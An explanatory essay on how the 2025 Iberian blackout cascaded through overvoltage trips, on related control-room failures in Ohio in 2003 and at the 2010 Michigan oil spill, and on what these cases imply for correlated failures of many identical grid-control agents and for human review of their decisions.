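A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces it in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, which changes a lot. Suppose a line always produces 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 100 at full current, a net absorption of 40. At half the current it absorbs only 25, so it produces a net 35 and pushes the voltage up. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends towards high voltage.

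Generators in conventional power stations can correct this automatically and smoothly. Operators can also connect large coils called shunt reactors. Wind and solar farms feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can help control voltage if programmed to.

Too much voltage damages equipment, so a relay disconnects, or trips, a plant when the voltage passes a set value. This protects the plant, but the rest of the grid must then run without it. Grid operators prepare for such losses with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

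### 28 April 2025

Wind and solar farms were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity that day. Ten conventional power stations were providing voltage control, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar farms were. The operator had told another station to connect, but it wasn't ready in time.

Between 11:04 and 11:09, the voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts (kV) at some substations and two railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped, an early sign of trouble. The main network's voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, inferred that the transformers' owner had not adjusted them quickly enough for the rise.

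The grid began to oscillate at 12:03 because of the controls of a single renewable plant. In a second episode, from 12:19, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe. Operators followed an agreed procedure and reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors. The oscillations died down, but each step also raised the voltage. By 12:32 the voltage on the main network, nominally 400 kV, was still below 420 kV.

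The sequence of events after that comes from Bialek and from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units lose 208 MW, and local networks draw about 317 MW more |
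| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The AC lines to Morocco and France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

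The blackout cut off all electricity demand in both countries, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The main network's voltage near Granada was 417.9 kV, 4.5 per cent above nominal, just before the transformer tripped. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), later revised to use the panel's final report, explains that the relay measured the voltage on the transformer's other side, where the nominal value is 220 kV. The transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage there higher relative to nominal, and it had reached the relay's limit of 10 per cent above. A person or agent watching only the main network would have seen an acceptable reading.

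### How each trip led to the next

Most Spanish wind and solar farms ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a typical setting, they absorbed about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt. When they reduced their output by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 Mvar less, and the voltage rose.

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power when they tripped, and the Badajoz plants had been absorbing 202 Mvar. Losing them raised the voltage further, which tripped more plants. Each trip also left the lines carrying less power, so the lines absorbed less reactive power.

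Albustami and Taha express the condition for the next trip as a ratio:

K = voltage rise at a plant's relay ÷ margin left before the relay trips

If K reaches 1 and the voltage stays high for the relay's set delay, the plant disconnects. Suppose every 100 Mvar of lost absorption raises the voltage at nearby plants by 2 kV. The first reduction in output then adds 2 kV, the Granada trip 3.3 kV and the Badajoz trips 4 kV. A plant that started 5 kV below its limit would disconnect after the Granada trip, and one that started 8 kV below would disconnect after the Badajoz trips. Real sensitivities vary with distance, and the panel's static models reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV by which the voltage near Granada rose in about a minute.

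The automatic defences made the overvoltage worse. As power stations disconnected, the frequency fell, and the defence plan responded by cutting off customers. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines even more lightly loaded. The plan worked as designed, and the panel found that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report's finding that extra inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, would not have prevented the loss of synchronism either.

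The overvoltage that brought down two national grids was too brief to count as a voltage violation on the official scale of grid incidents. The scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, and Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

### What the panel blamed, and what the parties dispute

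The panel blamed the blackout on a combination of weaknesses in voltage control and protection rather than a single root cause. Several of these weaknesses, including the fixed power factor, were known beforehand or at least easy to find. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the power factor problem and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

Conventional power stations also did less than planned. At several of them, reactive power matched the required value in fewer than 75 per cent of the samples taken that morning. The rules didn't specify how quickly a station had to respond and imposed no financial penalty for missing the target. Red Eléctrica checked performance only afterwards, for payments and monthly reports.

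At 12:32, about 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was not connected. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and did not have enough time. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its main network, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that this left little or no margin. Some relays had settings below the required limits, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither observe nor control, also disconnected.

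ENTSO-E says its report does not assign liability, which the parties have disputed since 2025. A Spanish government report of June 2025 put much of the responsibility on Red Eléctrica for scheduling the wrong mix of power stations, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Red Eléctrica replied that plants had disconnected while the voltage was still within legal limits, and that the combined events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. In June 2026, the association of large electricity companies again blamed Red Eléctrica, accusing it of running the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation despite earlier warnings about voltage (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)).

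Red Eléctrica's defence depends partly on what the voltage was when the plants tripped, and accounts differ. Bialek writes that transmission voltages in Spain stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, but Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage passed 435 kV during the trips up to that moment. They may be describing different substations. The Granada case suggests that both sides could be partly right, since the voltage at a plant can reach its relay's limit while the main network's voltage is still within the network's limit.

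The argument about N-1 is more convincing as a criticism of the rule than as a defence. The first big trip removed 355 MW while Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW, so the country still had plenty of power. Standard checks calculate the steady flows and voltages on the main network after each possible loss, but they leave out the relays inside plants, so they can't show that one loss will set off the next.

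Spain's competition regulator has about fifty cases open over the blackout and expects to close them in March 2027, finishing with Red Eléctrica's (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). By 3 December 2026 it had calculated its first proposed fines, which are for minor breaches and can't exceed €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). Three cases concern alleged very serious breaches, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026).

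### Ten plants with one setting

The N-1 rule makes sense if plants fail separately. Suppose a disturbance has a 1 per cent chance of tripping each of ten plants, independently of the others. The chance that all ten trip is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is small enough to ignore. Now suppose all ten use the same relay setting, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a disturbance reaches a faulty setting. Either all ten trip or none do, and the chance of losing all ten is 0.01.

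Both cases average one trip per ten disturbances, so counting trips alone would not distinguish them. Two or more plants trip together in only about 0.4 per cent of disturbances if the plants are independent, but with the shared setting, every disturbance that trips one plant trips them all. A good record for each plant is therefore little evidence of how the group will behave. Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure.

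Spain's plants were between these extremes. They had different owners and different relay settings, but nearly all the renewable ones followed the same fixed-power-factor rule, and all were exposed to the same rising voltage. Their responses were therefore correlated even though they didn't all share one faulty setting.

### Data centres in Virginia

A purer case of identical responses, this time on the demand side, occurred in Virginia on 10 July 2024. A fault on a 230 kV line caused data centres to disconnect about 1,500 MW of demand at nearly the same moment, which grid operators had not expected. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, warns in its *Incident Review* that even a fault the grid clears normally can remove a large amount of such demand.

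When a fault trips a power line, automatic equipment often reconnects the line shortly afterwards, because many faults clear by themselves. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again. The data centres' protection systems counted these dips and typically switched a site to its backup supply after three in a minute. The site then stayed on backup until somebody reconnected it by hand. NERC staff call this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours, according to Power Magazine.

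Each rule is sensible on its own. Reconnecting a line quickly restores power to customers, and a data centre has good reason to disconnect from a supply that keeps dipping. But together, the rules caused a routine fault to disconnect as much demand as a large power station could serve.

This time the grid withstood the disturbance. With less demand, the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, above the normal 60, and took four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7 per cent above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitors to lower it. Although Spain had lost generation and Virginia had lost demand, the voltage rose in both because the lines were carrying less power. NERC points out that planners have traditionally prepared for sudden losses of generation, not of demand on this scale (NS Energy).

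PJM, the region's grid operator, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and an even larger one after that, on 22 July. Its operating committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centres were disconnecting too early.

### Many copies of one learned controller

None of these events involved a learned controller, so any lesson for learning agents is an inference. But the inference is fairly direct where a company installs the same frozen policy at many sites, because the copies have the same parameters and therefore the same weaknesses. If one copy responds badly to an unusual voltage, the others will probably do so too when they get similar readings, and a grid disturbance gives many sites similar readings at once.

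If 60 solar farms of 50 MW each run the same policy, the N-1 rule still treats them as 60 separate elements, and losing any one would hardly matter. But if the policy shuts them all down in response to the same reading, the grid loses 3,000 MW, about 50% more than Spain lost in the three big groups of trips. Each copy could have passed every test at its own site. When planning, the operator should count the policy itself as one element that can fail.

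A policy that works as intended can also cause this. Agents that maximise revenue may all cut output when the price drops, and prices usually change at fixed times. Power Magazine mentions market schedule changes as a cause of fast swings in output in Spain. A random delay at each site would help. If the 60 farms spread their reductions over ten minutes, the grid would lose about 5 MW a second instead of 3,000 MW in one step. The delay should apply only to commercial decisions, because in an emergency the grid may need every farm to respond immediately.

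Software updates can also correlate failures that were previously independent. A company that updates all 60 of its sites on one night replaces tested controllers with copies of the same new one. Updating a few sites first gives engineers a chance to find mistakes, as long as those sites go through a disturbance before the rest are updated. Retraining each copy on local data makes the copies less alike, but BCOOLER's ten networks show that models built the same way can still give the same wrong answer.

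Recovery has similar risks because operators restart a grid in small, fragile islands, and too much uncontrolled generation can make them collapse again. The panel therefore recommended clear rules for reconnecting solar power after a blackout. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions from within failed. If sixty agents all reconnect as soon as the voltage returns, they could collapse an island that an operator has just restarted, even if each agent should reconnect that way on an ordinary day.

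### Controllers that react to one another

Several controllers can also be unstable together when each is stable alone. Suppose N identical controllers measure the same voltage error at the same moment, and each corrects a fraction k of it. After one round,

new error = (1 − N × k) × old error

With k at 0.3, one controller leaves 70 per cent of the error after each round, so the error soon disappears and a test of that controller alone would show no problem. Six controllers together overshoot but still reduce the error. With seven, the factor is −1.1, so the error changes sign and grows each round. With ten, it doubles each round, and an error of 2 kV becomes 16 kV in the opposite direction after three rounds.

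This is often less severe with real controllers, because they act at slightly different times and measure different voltages. But engineers already have trouble with simpler devices. Bialek describes voltage oscillations in northern Scotland in 2021, in an area dominated by wind farms, that appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason. He writes that engineers understand individual inverters well but don't yet understand the effects of connecting thousands of them.

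Agents with different goals can also interfere with one another. The Virginia event is the clearest observed example of such interference between two automatic rules. In Spain, human operators created a similar conflict when their steps to damp the oscillations raised the voltage. If one agent damped oscillations and another limited voltage, the first could use up the second's margin without breaking any of its own limits. Finding such problems requires simulating the agents together, which is difficult when they belong to competing companies that don't share their models. A grid operator could at least require each company to limit how fast its sites change their output and to report which sites use the same controller.

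### What tests of grid-operating agents have measured

The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. Agents ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations and, in later rounds, changing the output of power stations. They scored higher for keeping the grid running at low cost. In 2020, one track added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and another varied the share of renewable energy. A 2021 round also tested whether agents could warn a human operator before getting into trouble, which would be useful to overseers.

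More recent work has mostly made the comparison stricter. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues built *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark based on RTE's simulation software, with help from grid operators. They tested standard reinforcement learning methods on it and concluded that real grids will need new methods.

These tests do include one kind of cascade, in which a line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. But the simulator calculates only one steady state for every five minutes. The Iberian collapse took 84 seconds from the first rise in voltage to the last disconnection, so it would fit inside a single step. A good score is therefore no evidence that an agent could prevent such a collapse or avoid causing one.

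Random test scenarios are also unlikely to include rare events. If one week in 10,000 contains the conditions for a cascade, a test of 1,000 random weeks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. An opponent that attacks the grid makes dangerous situations more common, but only the kinds its designers thought of. Few would have thought of a cascade driven by high voltage before 2025. Bialek notes that researchers had paid much less attention to high voltage than to low voltage.

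### Could faster automatic control have stopped it?

Spain arguably had too little automation. According to the final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual voltage control was too slow to help in the last 38 seconds, and only fast automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise. In France, about half the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 MW help control voltage, and the country had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse reached it.

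Albustami and Taha tested the idea in a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, set up to resemble Spain just before the collapse. They reduced the output of its renewable plants by 708 MW over 48 seconds. The first plant tripped after about 15 seconds, and four seconds later the area separated from the rest of the grid. When they let the same plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, no plant tripped.

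However, the highest voltage at any plant's relay was just under 1.099 times nominal, close to the 1.10 at which the relays were set to trip. The researchers had added an artificial surplus of reactive power to create the dangerous state, and their simulated grid lost generation faster than Spain's did. The simulation supports the case for automatic control, but it can't show how much margin Spain would have had.

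The relays and the load shedding were also fast, but they made the collapse worse, so speed is useful only in the right kind of automation. In a simulation of Britain's grid, lengthening the relays' delay from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds cut the number of plants that tripped from 17 to 6. Longer delays expose equipment to high voltage for longer, so plant owners can't extend them indefinitely. But a grid probably benefits if its plants correct the voltage quickly and disconnect a little more slowly.

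The control that worked in the simulation is a fixed rule under which a plant absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, so it doesn't require a learning agent. Engineers can read, test and limit the rule, and it acts at the plant in a fraction of a second. Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. A correlated response is an advantage here, provided it isn't strong enough to overshoot, because the grid needs many plants to absorb more reactive power at the same time.

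An agent could have contributed more in the half hour before, when operators were choosing which lines to connect and which reactors to disconnect. A person would have had time to review its advice then, but not during the final minute. For this kind of decision, Albustami and Taha built a conventional program that estimates whether a planned action or a sudden loss would trip other plants. In one set of 74 possible events, it flagged all 33 that led to further trips in a full simulation, along with 11 harmless ones. It needed 220 seconds on one processor core, so it would have to run before a voltage rise begins.

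The program also needs the voltage at each plant's relay. In tests on four standard grid models, measurements from the main network alone were not enough to rule out a trip at 98 per cent of the plants. Grid operators can get this data by measuring the voltage inside the plants or by calculating it from each plant's power and transformer settings.

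## Control-room failures in the 2003 blackout and the 2010 Michigan oil spill

Better measurements help only if someone notices what they show and believes it. In Ohio in 2003, accurate data about failing power lines reached a utility's computers, but its alarm software had stopped and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. In Michigan in 2010, the alarms worked, but a pipeline company's staff explained them away for 17 hours while oil ran into a river. Neither control room had a learning agent, but both had a person at a screen with the authority to stop the equipment, a safeguard that many plans for overseeing agents rely on.

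### A quiet screen in Ohio

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, used software that sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a reading passed a limit. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that the alarm program stalled on one event, and new data accumulated until they overflowed its buffers. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the failure to a fault in four million lines of code.

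The rest of the system mostly kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the failed lines by searching through their displays one at a time, but they had no reason to, because they didn't know the alarms had stopped. Engineers can set up a separate alarm that goes off if the alarm system fails, but FirstEnergy's system didn't have one.

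| Time | On the grid or the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalls | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | A line shared with the neighbouring utility AEP trips and reconnects | AEP calls at 14:32; the operators have no alarm for it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | Main server fails, then its backup | Automatic pages reach the IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | First major line trips for good | Nobody notices |
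| 15:32 | Second major line trips | Power stations and the regional coordinator, MISO, start calling |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP trips for good | At 15:42, an operator tells the IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips | The blackout starts to spread beyond Ohio |

The first three lines tripped because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The first line was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, so the cascade spread mainly through overloads at first, unlike the one in Spain, which spread through overvoltage. By 16:12 the grid had broken up across eight states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, and the 61,800 MW lost was roughly twice the demand that Spain and Portugal lost in 2025. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

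### Why the telephone calls didn't help

When AEP called at 14:32, FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, and the operator replied that without an alarm there was no problem. Because FirstEnergy still trusted its failed alarm system, AEP decided a minute later to treat the correct record from its own working equipment as a "fluke".

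From 15:35, calls came in quick succession. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and, in the last of three calls, warned that the plant was about to disconnect. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a problem on another utility's system. At 15:56 they still thought AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

One odd call is weak evidence, because the caller may be mistaken. Half a dozen from different places within 15 minutes are much stronger evidence, but only to someone who knows about all of them. The Task Force found that the operators rarely shared what they heard. Some sat across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and the room had no wall map showing which lines were out.

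The operators also judged each call against the same screen, which showed no alarms. They could have used the first call to check whether the screen was right. The system still held accurate data on the circuit breakers, and comparing that data with AEP's account would probably have taken a few minutes.

The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08. Its startup checks showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They didn't ask the operators, who could have told them that no alarm had arrived for almost an hour. Meanwhile, the pens on several paper charts in the control room were drawing straight lines at the last value received, much like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

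NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions by people and organisations, which could have trimmed the trees and trained the operators. That is right about responsibility, but working alarms would still have given the operators 36 minutes to act between the first and third line failures. The Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting off 500 to 1,000 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that time, less than 2 per cent of what the blackout eventually cut off, would have kept the fourth line in service. It is less clear whether FirstEnergy could have done this in time, because it could disconnect few customers by remote control.

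### Seventeen hours of alarms in Edmonton

Line 6B carries heavy crude oil 293 miles (472 kilometres) from Indiana to Ontario. Its owner, Enbridge, controlled it from Edmonton in western Canada. The following account comes from *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, a corroded section of the pipe split open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Three alarms appeared almost at once. Within five minutes, the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, issued its alarm for the largest category of leak.

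An analyst responsible for judging these alarms attributed this one to column separation, a pocket of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full. This happens fairly often when a line stops or starts, and it can affect pressure and flow in ways that resemble a leak. The alarm soon cleared, which reassured the operators. But it would have cleared with or without a leak, because the software detects imbalances in the flow and the flow had stopped.

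The next shift restarted the line at 04:04, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. Company rules required a shutdown if the operators couldn't resolve a column separation in ten minutes. Instead, they followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and they pumped for about an hour. The pressure beyond Marshall stayed near zero. By then the operator was pumping in 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator told a colleague there that the line had either drained or was leaking.

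At 06:35 the shift leader called a supervisor. The analyst told them that the alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because the analyst had used column separation to explain the alarm and then used the same explanation as a reason to ignore it. The supervisor advised trying again, and the operator pumped for another half hour from 07:20.

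A third shift took over at about 08:00. One of its operators found the previous evening's sudden pressure drop in the recorded data and reported it. The shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager thought this was unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report oil, and agreed to a third restart. At 11:17, before the restart began, a gas company worker called to report oil running into a creek. Enbridge began closing valves within minutes.

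The pipe released about 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres), 81 per cent of it (683,436 gallons) during the two restarts. The cleanup had cost more than $767 million by 2012, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

The two restarts lasted about 91 minutes in total. If the oil escaped at a steady rate, stopping each restart after ten minutes would have reduced the amount spilled during them from 683,000 gallons to about 150,000.

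### How a wrong explanation survived three shifts

The explanation was physically possible. The operators pumped for about an hour at 396,000 gallons an hour, and roughly 325,000 gallons of that oil were not received. A pipe of this size holds about 187,000 gallons a mile, so 1.7 miles of empty pipe in the 293-mile line could have accounted for all the missing oil.

Other evidence counted against column separation, which usually occurs where a pipe changes height. The ground near Marshall is fairly flat, and leak alarms were rare on this line. The NTSB found that the staff checked neither the height profile nor the alarm history before accepting the analyst's view. They relied on their experience of pipelines in general, where a leak alarm during a restart was usually harmless.

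The analyst had no authority over the operation but led it in practice, because the supervisor and shift leaders thought the analyst knew more and deferred. Shift changes made the explanation harder to question. One shift leader on the second crew wasn't told about the first evening's leak alarm, and the third crew took over with column separation already treated as the established problem. The operator who went back to the recorded readings got much closer to the truth than the people who discussed the explanation.

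Residents had been reporting a strong smell since 21:25 the previous evening, but they called the emergency number, not Enbridge. The manager was therefore wrong to treat the lack of calls to the company as evidence against a spill. Firefighters searched for a gas leak and found none, so dispatchers told later callers that the fire service had already investigated.

Silence is good evidence only if trouble would have broken it. Suppose the manager starts with a 5 per cent chance of a leak. If nine leaks in ten would have produced a call to Enbridge by morning, silence lowers the chance to

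0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

If only two leaks in ten would have set off an alarm, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a leak only to 4 per cent. FirstEnergy's operators also took silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, but their alarm system had stopped working. Someone who supervises an agent and receives no warnings is in a similar position until they know that a warning would have reached them.

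### How many alarms a person can handle

People also miss true alarms because there are too many alarms. In 2003 MISO's computers registered FirstEnergy's first line failure, but as a change in some circuit breakers, and MISO's staff had to look up which line those breakers belonged to. At about the same time, another program was listing several hundred possible overloads and other violations. The staff did not discover until that evening that the line had tripped.

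The published limits come mainly from ISA-18.2, an American standard, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users. EEMUA (2024) is now in its fourth edition, and both standards are aligned with the guide, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from a chemical engineers' institution, puts the limits side by side:

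| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The first target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These figures suit large process plants with central control rooms, and other sites may need different ones.

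The first target is an average, so a console that received 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day would exactly meet it. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets, when they would be most useful.

The explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales on 24 July 1994 is the standard example of an alarm flood. A storm had disrupted the refinery that morning, and staff spent about five hours trying to keep the unit running. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it and eventually escaped through the flare system. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with displays that gave no overview of the process. In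 the last eleven minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms. Even split equally, that is about 125 per person in ten minutes, more than twelve times the flood threshold.

Nobody could have assessed an alarm every few seconds. An overview comparing the liquid entering and leaving each vessel might have been more useful than all 275 alarms, because it could have exposed the shut valve.

Plants can usually begin by fixing the few alarms that repeat most often. But the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may mean cutting the number of alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition. Agents' requests for help could easily offset this reduction. If each of 500 agents asked for help once a day,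 the requests alone would be more than three times the first target for one console.

Line 6B shows that keeping alarms within the limits isn't enough. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports 16 high-priority alarms over the whole event, about one an hour. The staff had time to think about them but still reached the wrong conclusion.

### When nearly every alarm is false

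Suppose a plant has 2,000 sensors, each sensor gives one false alarm per 100 days, and one real leak in that time sets off one alarm. Then

share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ (2,000 + 1)

or one in 2,001. The operators get about 20 alarms a day, one every 72 minutes, which is comfortably within the published target. Yet someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.95 per cent of the time. Sensors with a tenth as many false alarms would improve the figure only to one in 201.

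Requiring two signals helps much more. Suppose engineers arrange the sensors in 1,000 pairs and count an alarm only if both sensors in a pair go off within the same ten-minute period. There are 14,400 such periods in 100 days. If false alarms are independent, the 1,000 pairs together produce about 0.07 false double alarms in that time, and about 14 in 15 double alarms are real.

Requiring two sensors to agree means that a leak that reaches only one goes unreported. It also depends on false alarms being independent, and a restart that disturbs the pressure along a whole pipeline can set off both sensors at once. Enbridge's procedures included a sensible version of this rule, which required an immediate shutdown after three or more signs of a leak. But on the first evening several of the alarms kept clearing and reappearing, and the staff attributed them to one harmless cause.

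A low chance that an alarm is real is also a poor reason to ignore it when the possible loss is large. If an alarm has a one in 2,001 chance of being real and the loss would be $767 million, it is worth spending up to about $383,000 to check it, provided that checking would prevent the loss. Sending somebody to walk a short stretch of pipe costs far less. Low base rates are therefore a good reason to make checks cheap and routine, but they don't justify restarting the pumps.

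### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people have trouble supervising automation. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they didn't know how to automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. The operator also has to check decisions by a computer that the company installed because it makes those decisions better. If the computer uses more data than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for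 it until it no longer can.

Operators need skills to take over from automation, and those skills fade without use. An operator who has mostly watched has had little practice, but has to step in when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation, which rarely requires intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

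Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one. Few of the Enbridge staff involved in the 2010 spill had dealt with a rupture, and most of the operators knew leaks mainly from annual exercises. Operators can't easily gain this experience on the job. If a line ruptured once in 20 years and five crews shared the work, each crew would face a rupture about once a century.

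Simulators can let operators practise handling faults, although Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Her argument is weaker where a conventional controller can take over instead of a person, as at Google's BCOOLER sites. Even then, someone may still have to recognise that the agent is failing.

Recent experiments in medicine suggest that recognising wrong automated advice is difficult too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists and 45 per cent for very experienced ones.

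*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. This is a problem for industrial oversight, because companies usually install an agent where they expect it to outperform their operators. However, most of the experiments measured average performance on many ordinary decisions, and an overseer who makes those slightly worse can still be worth having if they prevent an explosion.

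### Reviewing 144,000 decisions a day

The numbers also get in the way. Five hundred agents that each act every five minutes make

500 × 288 = 144,000 decisions a day

A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision for eight hours reviews 960, or 0.7 per cent of a day's total. Reviewing them all would take 150 people a day, and Google's operators found it too laborious to carry out the advice of just one system. Thirty seconds is enough to see that a valve command is out of range, but it can be too short to find subtler problems. The Enbridge operator who found the pressure drop had to look back over hours of data.

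The reviewer could take a random sample. If b of the day's decisions are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about

1 − (1 − 1/150)^b

If there is one bad decision, the sample has a 0.7 per cent chance of including it. With 100 bad decisions, the chance of including at least one is about 49 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost 100 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a policy that is often wrong, but it will nearly always miss a rare disaster. The reviewer can improve the odds by sampling one or two decisions from every agent, which guarantees that the sample includes any agent that is wrong all day. Even so, the review comes after the valve has moved. A reviewer who sees isolated decisions may also miss a drift in which each step looks acceptable, as happened on Rosenthal's simulated distillation column.

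### Reviewing only the exceptions

Software can instead send reviewers only the decisions that break a rule or look unusual. If it flags 0.5 per cent of decisions, one person can review all 720 flagged decisions in six hours. Alarm systems already work this way, and it uses people's time much better than random sampling does.

Reviewing only the exceptions that software flags has the same weaknesses seen in the two accidents and at Milford Haven. The software may have no rule for the fault that occurs. Exceptions also arrive together, because a storm or a grid disturbance affects many sites at once. If 100 of the 500 agents raised an exception in the same five-minute cycle, a reviewer would need 50 minutes to review them all, and each agent would have acted ten more times by then.

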